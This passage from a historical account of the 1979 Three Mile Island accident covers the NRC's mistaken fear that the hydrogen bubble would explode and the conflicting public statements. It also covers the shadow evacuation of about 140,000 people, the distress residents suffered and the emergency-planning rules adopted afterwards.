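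Some of the data came from reactors very unlike TMI-2. The Idaho engineers started from measurements at Cooper, a boiling-water reactor, and scaled them to the heat TMI-2 was still producing. In a boiling-water reactor, steam constantly carries hydrogen away from the water in the core, so oxygen can escape without recombining. The engineers calculated that the bubble was 2.2 percent oxygen and would need at least four or five more days to reach 5 percent, and they stressed that this estimate was extremely conservative. Other data came from a test reactor that ran at only 150 psi. Murley recognized that neither reactor was directly comparable. After midnight he told Mattson that the picture was confused, but that a conservative estimate seemed to be 1 percent a day. By 9:00 a.m. Mattson was using that number in the group's best judgment of the real danger.

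Several people had already given the NRC better advice. A Babcock and Wilcox engineer had told the agency on Thursday night that no excess oxygen was forming, and James Taylor of the same company repeated this late Saturday. Mattson testified that he never received this information. Robert Ritzmann, a consultant, told Saul Levine, the NRC's head of research, that the estimate of 1 percent a day was probably too high. Ritzmann thought the true rate was at most 0.1 percent and might be zero, though he lacked the data to calculate it. Levine's deputy, Robert Budnitz, remembered receiving Schwarz's preliminary results early Sunday morning.

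Levine and Budnitz were at the 9:00 meeting. If Budnitz remembered the time correctly, someone there had already heard the right answer, so poor communication explains only part of the mistake. But Schwarz did not confirm his results until shortly after midday, and Ritzmann had offered an opinion without a calculation. Mattson, by contrast, had a number that several laboratories seemed to support.

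### The argument in the hangar

Victor Stello, Denton's deputy at the site, had meanwhile told Denton there was no danger of an explosion, because the hydrogen in the water would recombine with any oxygen, as it did in normal operation. Hendrie and Mattson drove from the Sunday meeting to Harrisburg's airport and met Denton and Stello in a hangar minutes before President Carter landed at 1:00 p.m. Mattson and Stello had not spoken since Friday morning. Mattson presented the estimates and listed the experts behind them. "And Stello tells me I am crazy," he later recalled. Stello insisted the rate was wrong but admitted he could not yet prove it. Denton had no time to settle the dispute, so he briefed Carter on the uncertainty.

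During Carter's visit, NRC staff telephoned more experts, including some at the reactor manufacturers Westinghouse and General Electric. By 3:00 p.m. Mattson had changed his mind. He described their conclusion as "It's not going to go boom."

The staff in Bethesda took longer to reach that conclusion. Shortly before 4:00 p.m., an hour after Mattson had dropped the explosion theory, three of the five commissioners, Kennedy, Peter Bradford and John Ahearne, met to discuss the conflicting estimates. They decided that Thornburgh should advise everyone within 2 miles of the plant to leave as a precaution against an explosion, unless the experts at the site had better information. Kennedy telephoned Hendrie, who assured him that hydrogen in the reactor would capture any oxygen.

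### Did the NRC have to assume the worst?

The NRC's caution was defensible. As on Friday, officials could not be sure of the core's condition. An explosion might have broken the cooling system while they were struggling to keep the fuel cool. Waiting for proof that oxygen was building up might have left too little time to move people. Hendrie was right to ask about oxygen on Friday night, and it made sense to make some preparations in case the bubble could explode.

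But the NRC could have assumed the worst without ignoring recombination. Schwarz also made a worst-case assumption, that every impurity reacted at the fastest possible rate, and he still found a large margin of safety. The NRC's rate of 1 percent a day depended on oxygen surviving in water full of hydrogen, though reactor operators relied every day on hydrogen to remove oxygen from the water. Mattson later conceded, under questioning by a member of the Kemeny Commission, that the information available on Saturday had been enough to show that no excess oxygen was forming.

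The NRC's own figures also showed that a detonation would not be possible for several days, which was enough time to resolve a disagreement between its experts. Caution about an explosion had its own risks, because it gave officials a reason to get rid of the bubble quickly, and venting it would have meant lowering the pressure and letting the gas expand. On Saturday Hendrie told reporters that trying to force the bubble out might itself require a precautionary evacuation out to 10 or 20 miles.

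### What happened to the bubble?

New measurements on Sunday afternoon showed that the bubble was shrinking. The Kemeny Commission reported that the gas had spread through the system in smaller bubbles. It wrote that nobody knew why, but that neither Met-Ed nor the NRC had caused this on purpose. The Rogovin report, published in January 1980 by the NRC's Special Inquiry Group under Mitchell Rogovin, instead credited Met-Ed's operators with removing the bubble.

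The operators had two ways to remove hydrogen from the reactor water. They could let it come out of the water in the makeup tank, as radioactive gas had on Friday. They could also spray the water into the pressurizer, the tank that controlled the system's pressure, and vent the released gas into the containment building. As the water lost hydrogen, more would dissolve into it from the bubble.

Murley doubted this could have worked so fast. He calculated that the makeup tank route alone would have taken nearly a week. To remove 1,000 cubic feet in the reported two or three days, the operators would also have had to spray 15 gallons of water a minute and remove 90 percent of the hydrogen from that water. In June he had still not heard "a convincing story." Murley also suggested that some or even most of the bubble might have been steam. Engineers had worked out its size from how compressible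 the system's contents were, and steam is compressible too. But Honekamp and colleagues calculated that at 280°F steam could have made up only about 5 percent of the bubble. A large pocket of steam would have needed temperatures of around 550°F.

Larkins's estimates partly support the Rogovin report. They imply that the bubble still held about 10,000 standard cubic feet on April 4, so it had lost roughly 38,000 over four days rather than vanishing in two or three. Over the same period, hydrogen in the containment building rose from 1.7 to 2.3 percent, an increase of about 13,000 standard cubic feet. About 5,400 more was in a waste gas tank. Up to half of the missing gas was therefore where the operators' venting would have sent it. The estimates are rough and don't account for the rest.

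## What was the public told, and why did about 140,000 people leave?

The experts who disagreed about oxygen over the weekend argued mostly by telephone. People near the plant relied on radio, television and press conferences, where the company, NRC headquarters and the NRC's team at the site repeatedly contradicted one another.

### Three days of conflicting statements

Late on Friday morning, while Hendrie and Thornburgh were still working out what to advise, John Herbein of Met-Ed briefed reporters in Middletown. The reporters had already heard about the reading of 1,200 millirems per hour. Herbein said he had not, and gave a figure of 300 to 350. He may have been honest, since the reading fell soon after 8:01, but to the reporters it looked like another attempt to play down the accident. When they pressed him, he said he didn't know why Met-Ed had to "tell you each and every thing that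 we do." By then Met-Ed had lost its credibility with the press and with state and local officials, and the Kemeny Commission blamed this partly on the company's slowness to confirm bad news.

That afternoon Dudley Thompson, an NRC official in Bethesda, told reporters that a meltdown was possible, and United Press International sent out an urgent story. Walter Cronkite opened the CBS evening news by saying that "the horror tonight is that it could get much worse." The NRC's commissioners then issued a statement that there was no imminent danger of a meltdown. Thompson and the commissioners did not really disagree. Hendrie had told Thornburgh that the chance of a meltdown was perhaps 1 percent, which made it possible but far from imminent. Neither the story nor the statement gave the public a number. The commission found that reporters had trouble interpreting this kind of language throughout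 the accident, especially when their sources were unsure of the odds themselves.

At 11:00 a.m. on Saturday, Herbein announced that the bubble had shrunk by two-thirds and that he personally thought the crisis was over. About an hour later, Denton said the crisis would not be over until the reactor was in cold shutdown, with its water below the boiling point at ordinary pressure.

The most frightening report came at 8:23 that night, when the Associated Press (AP) said that federal officials thought the bubble was showing signs of becoming explosive. A fuller version said this could happen within two days. Late that evening, Denton appeared with Thornburgh in Harrisburg and said there was no combustible mixture in the reactor vessel or the containment building, and "no near-term danger at all." He also denied that anyone at the NRC disagreed, and attributed the confusion to the way things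 had been presented.

Mattson's estimates that day show that AP had accurately reported the view in Bethesda. Denton was right about the gas, but the argument in the airport hangar the next day showed he was wrong that his agency agreed about it. Residents who heard both reports could not tell which NRC official to believe.

The Kemeny Commission did not think the press had exaggerated. Its staff analyzed the sources quoted in news coverage and found more reassuring statements than alarming ones about the state of the accident. A separate survey of 42 newspapers found that most covered the accident much as the wire services and major networks did, while a few used headlines and graphics to make it look more frightening. The count of statements is good evidence that reporters didn't seek out only alarming voices, but weaker evidence about what people took away from the news. One warning of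 an explosion can outweigh several assurances that radiation is low, especially when some of them come from a company people no longer believe.

### Denton becomes the spokesman

By Saturday the White House and Thornburgh had informally agreed on who would speak. Denton would issue all statements from the site about the reactor. The governor's office would be the only source on evacuation and other protective measures, and the White House would coordinate comment on federal relief.

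This helped because reporters could question an engineer who had access to the plant, and people no longer had to weigh his answers against Met-Ed's daily briefings. But officials in Bethesda were still talking to reporters, and the AP story, which came from them, showed how easily the arrangement could fail.

The commission credited the agreement with bringing "some order out of the chaos" but identified two gaps. Nobody was responsible for collecting off-site radiation readings and giving them to the public. The Bureau of Radiation Protection, the Department of Energy, the NRC and Met-Ed were all taking measurements, but a parent deciding whether to leave could not get a current figure from any of them. The agreement also gave Met-Ed no role in informing the public.

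After its conduct since Wednesday, Met-Ed had little claim to a larger role in informing the public. But the industry was now right about the question that worried people most. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox had told the NRC, but not the public, that no excess oxygen was forming. According to the Kemeny Commission, Babcock and Wilcox had decided not to comment on the accident, even when its officials believed that others were giving out misinformation. Met-Ed's Herbein was right that the worst was past but wrong about the bubble, which was still there on Sunday. A larger role for Met-Ed would therefore have corrected one error and probably added others.

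The agreement left the counties worse off. Once Denton arrived, the governor's office focused on him and the other federal officials, and the state nearly stopped giving local governments useful information. Henderson, the head of PEMA, attended none of the governor's briefings or press conferences after Friday night because the governor's office no longer invited him. PEMA still got status reports from the Bureau of Radiation Protection, but it had little to tell the county officials who would have had to evacuate people.

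Those officials spent Saturday night answering calls about the bubble. Shortly before midnight George Gekas, a state senator, telephoned Thornburgh to get information for Dauphin County and was told the governor was too busy to talk. He called Scranton and got the same answer. Gekas then told one of Scranton's aides that unless the state became more cooperative, the county would order its own evacuation at 9:00 a.m. on Sunday. Scranton called the county's emergency center at 2:00 a.m. and visited it at 10:00. Henderson, who had arrived first, complained that he couldn't get information either. Kevin Molloy, the county's emergency director, thought Scranton was "totally shocked" to see how much work the county was doing.

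Gekas's threat worked, though he may not have intended to carry it out. Still, Dauphin County came within hours of a deadline for evacuating people because of an explosion that could not happen. Nobody had told county officials what Denton's own deputy thought of the danger.

### Carter's visit and the lifting of the advisory

After Denton's briefing at the airport on Sunday, April 1, President Carter toured the plant in yellow plastic shoe covers with his wife Rosalynn, Thornburgh and Denton.

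After touring the damaged plant with his wife, Carter said in Middletown that radiation levels in the area were safe. He warned residents that Thornburgh might ask them to take precautions while engineers changed the way they cooled the reactor. He asked them to follow any such instructions calmly, and said a request would "not indicate that danger is high." This was a fair account of what Carter knew at the time, though it was odd to tell people they were safe while preparing them to leave. His tour of the plant also gave people some indication of the risk.

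By late Sunday afternoon the NRC knew that the bubble would not explode. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC did not announce that day that its calculations had been wrong or that there was no danger, and that nobody told Thornburgh about the miscalculation. The NRC also did not disclose that the bubble was shrinking, partly because its experts were not yet certain that it was.

That uncertainty was a reasonable excuse for saying nothing about the bubble's size, but it does not explain why the NRC left the explosion story uncorrected for another night. The NRC had created the fear and told AP about it while its estimates were still changing by the hour, yet it required more certainty to issue a correction.

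On Monday, George Troffer of Met-Ed said that the bubble was essentially gone. Denton was more careful, reporting a dramatic decrease in its size. He also described the earlier estimates of oxygen as too conservative, because the NRC had left out recombination. Troffer's announcement was premature, as Herbein's had been. The NRC later estimated that about a fifth of the gas was still there on April 4.

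Thornburgh kept the advisory for pregnant women and preschool children in force for another week and lifted it on Monday, April 9. He had issued it as a precaution against further releases, not against an explosion, and the operators were still working on a badly damaged reactor. The schools near the plant reopened on April 10.

### How many people left

The usual figure for the number who left comes from a telephone survey by Mountain West Research, a consulting firm. In the summer of 1979, its interviewers reached about 1,500 households within 55 miles of the plant. Based on the survey, the NRC's research office reported in a memo to Denton that approximately 144,000 people living within 15 miles had left, or about 39 percent of the population in that area. This is an estimate scaled up from the sample, and nobody counted cars or people at the time.

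Other estimates of how many people left range from about 100,000 to 200,000, partly because they cover different areas. If 144,000 people were 39 percent of the population within 15 miles, about 369,000 people lived there. Around 744,000 lived within 20 miles, so another 375,000 lived in the outer ring. If only 15 percent of them left, the total would be 200,000. Using PEMA's lower count of 650,000 people within 20 miles, 20 percent of those in the outer ring would have had to leave to reach the same total. Researchers also had to decide whether to count people or households. If a mother took the children to her parents and her husband stayed for work, one researcher might count a household that left and another might count only the people who went.

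Some writers have mixed these figures up. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, stated that as many as 200,000 people had left, or about 39 percent of the population within 15 miles. That percentage belongs with the lower number, since 200,000 would have been 54 percent of the population implied by the NRC's memo.

Whichever total is right, far more people left than Thornburgh had advised to go. NIRS put the number of pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles at about 3,400, and the estimate of 144,000 departures is 42 times that. The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because young children would have left with family. But even if each of the 3,400 had taken three relatives along, the advisory would account for fewer than 14,000 departures, less than a tenth of the total.

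Distance affected who left, but less than officials had assumed when they limited the advisory to 5 miles. According to the Mountain West survey, about 60 percent of people within 5 miles left, compared with 44 percent of those 5 to 10 miles away and 32 percent of those 10 to 15 miles away. Since far more people lived in the outer rings, at least four in five of those who left came from outside the advisory area. Researchers call it a shadow evacuation when people leave areas that officials have not told anyone to leave.

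Evacuees traveled an average of 100 miles and stayed away an average of 5 days, according to the NRC memo, and most stayed with friends or relatives. NIRS cited another study with a median distance of 85 miles. The two figures are roughly consistent, because a few very long trips raise an average but hardly affect a median. The median is more than four times the radius of the largest evacuation PEMA was planning.

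### When they left and why

The AP story about an explosion cannot have started the exodus, because roughly half of those who left did so on Friday, the peak day, at least a day before AP's first report. Those who left during the day on Saturday also did so before it appeared, so more than half left without hearing it. The bubble and the possibility of a meltdown were already in the news, and either may have contributed.

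By the end of Friday, people had plenty of other reasons to leave, including Molloy's warning on the radio, the siren in Harrisburg and the advisory itself. People 8 miles from the plant were outside the advisory area, but for much of the day officials had been advising them to keep their windows shut.

When interviewers asked people why they had left, about 91 percent said the situation had seemed dangerous and 83 percent said the information was confusing. About 76 percent wanted to avoid the confusion or danger of a forced evacuation, and 61 percent wanted to protect their children. People could give more than one reason. They were also answering months later, when they knew how the accident had turned out and had heard many explanations for what their neighbors had done, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Even so, most of those who left did so partly because of contradictory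 statements.

### Was it panic?

The best argument for calling the evacuation a panic is its size. Tens of thousands of people who lived well outside the advisory area traveled about 100 miles to escape radiation that would have given most of them almost no dose.

However, panic normally means more than fear. It implies that people stopped thinking about what they were doing, and most of the evidence suggests that they didn't. About 61 percent of the people within 15 miles stayed. Those who left were more likely to live close to the plant, and most had arranged to stay with someone they knew. It was also sensible to want to avoid a forced evacuation, since state officials doubted that they could carry out a large one smoothly. A family that left on Friday with a full tank of gas avoided that risk by spending a few days with relatives. Most people also came back without waiting for official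 permission. Someone who left on Friday and stayed away for the average five days was home by Wednesday, April 4, five days before Thornburgh lifted the advisory.

People overestimated the danger, but so did the NRC, which had far better information.

Many of them were still badly frightened. Dohrenwend, Dohrenwend and colleagues (1979), in *Technical Staff Analysis Report on Behavioral Effects*, combined surveys of about 2,500 people for the Kemeny Commission. They measured demoralization, a psychological term for general distress, and interviewed clients of community mental health centers to determine what counted as an unusually high score. About 15 percent of household heads would ordinarily score that high, and the researchers estimated that the accident caused another 10 percent to do so immediately afterward. Distress was greatest among people living within 5 miles of the plant and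 among mothers and teenage siblings of preschool children.

The early estimate is rough because the April sample contained just 50 household heads from within 20 miles. With a sample that small, chance alone could move a result of 25 percent by about 12 points either way. The later samples had 54 people in May and 380 between July and early September. By then distress had mostly subsided, but some of the apparent recovery could come from a change of method. The researchers switched from mailed questionnaires to telephone interviews over the same period, and people may admit less distress to a stranger on the phone.

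The survey also cannot show whether the mothers were distressed by the accident or by hearing from the governor that their children were in special danger. Dohrenwend and colleagues described the distress as understandable given the "objective realities" of the threat, which they measured by whether people lived within 5 miles and had a preschool child. The governor's advisory used the same two criteria, and its 5-mile limit was not a measure of the danger. A comparison group of 328 mothers in Wilkes-Barre, about 90 miles away, does not help, since they faced neither the accident nor the advisory.

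In late May, researchers gave questionnaires to 632 students in the 7th, 9th and 11th grades of a nearby school district. Students whose families had evacuated were more distressed than those whose families had stayed. Being taken away may have frightened them, or the most frightened families may have been the ones that left.

Two effects lasted. Workers at Three Mile Island were still more demoralized in August and September than workers at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant about 40 miles away. The researchers could not attribute this to job worries or hostility from neighbors, because workers at the two plants reported similar levels of both. Residents remained more distrustful of the authorities and the utilities than the national average, as far as the researchers could estimate. The workers also distrusted federal and state authorities but generally trusted the utilities.

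### New rules for planning and public information

Met-Ed had planned for emergencies only within 2 miles of the plant because the NRC's planning zones were small. In 1980 the NRC began requiring emergency plans for a radius of about 10 miles to protect people from a radioactive plume, and about 50 miles to protect food and water. TMI-2 had received its full operating license without adequate state and local plans, but new plants no longer could. Utilities and governments also had to be able to start alerting people throughout the 10-mile zone within about 15 minutes.

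The rules also required operators to tell residents regularly how they would receive a warning and what to do, and to arrange in advance where reporters would get information and who would speak to them. One result is PA Post's pamphlet *Emergency Planning for the Three Mile Island Area*, which is addressed to everyone who lives, works or visits within 10 miles of the plant, with a request to keep it for reference.

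Planners also began to allow for people who leave without being told to. The NRC's guidance on estimating evacuation times tells utilities to assume that 20 percent of residents between 10 and 15 miles from the plant will leave. The Mountain West survey found that 32 percent of residents in that ring left in 1979, though no official had ordered anyone to evacuate.
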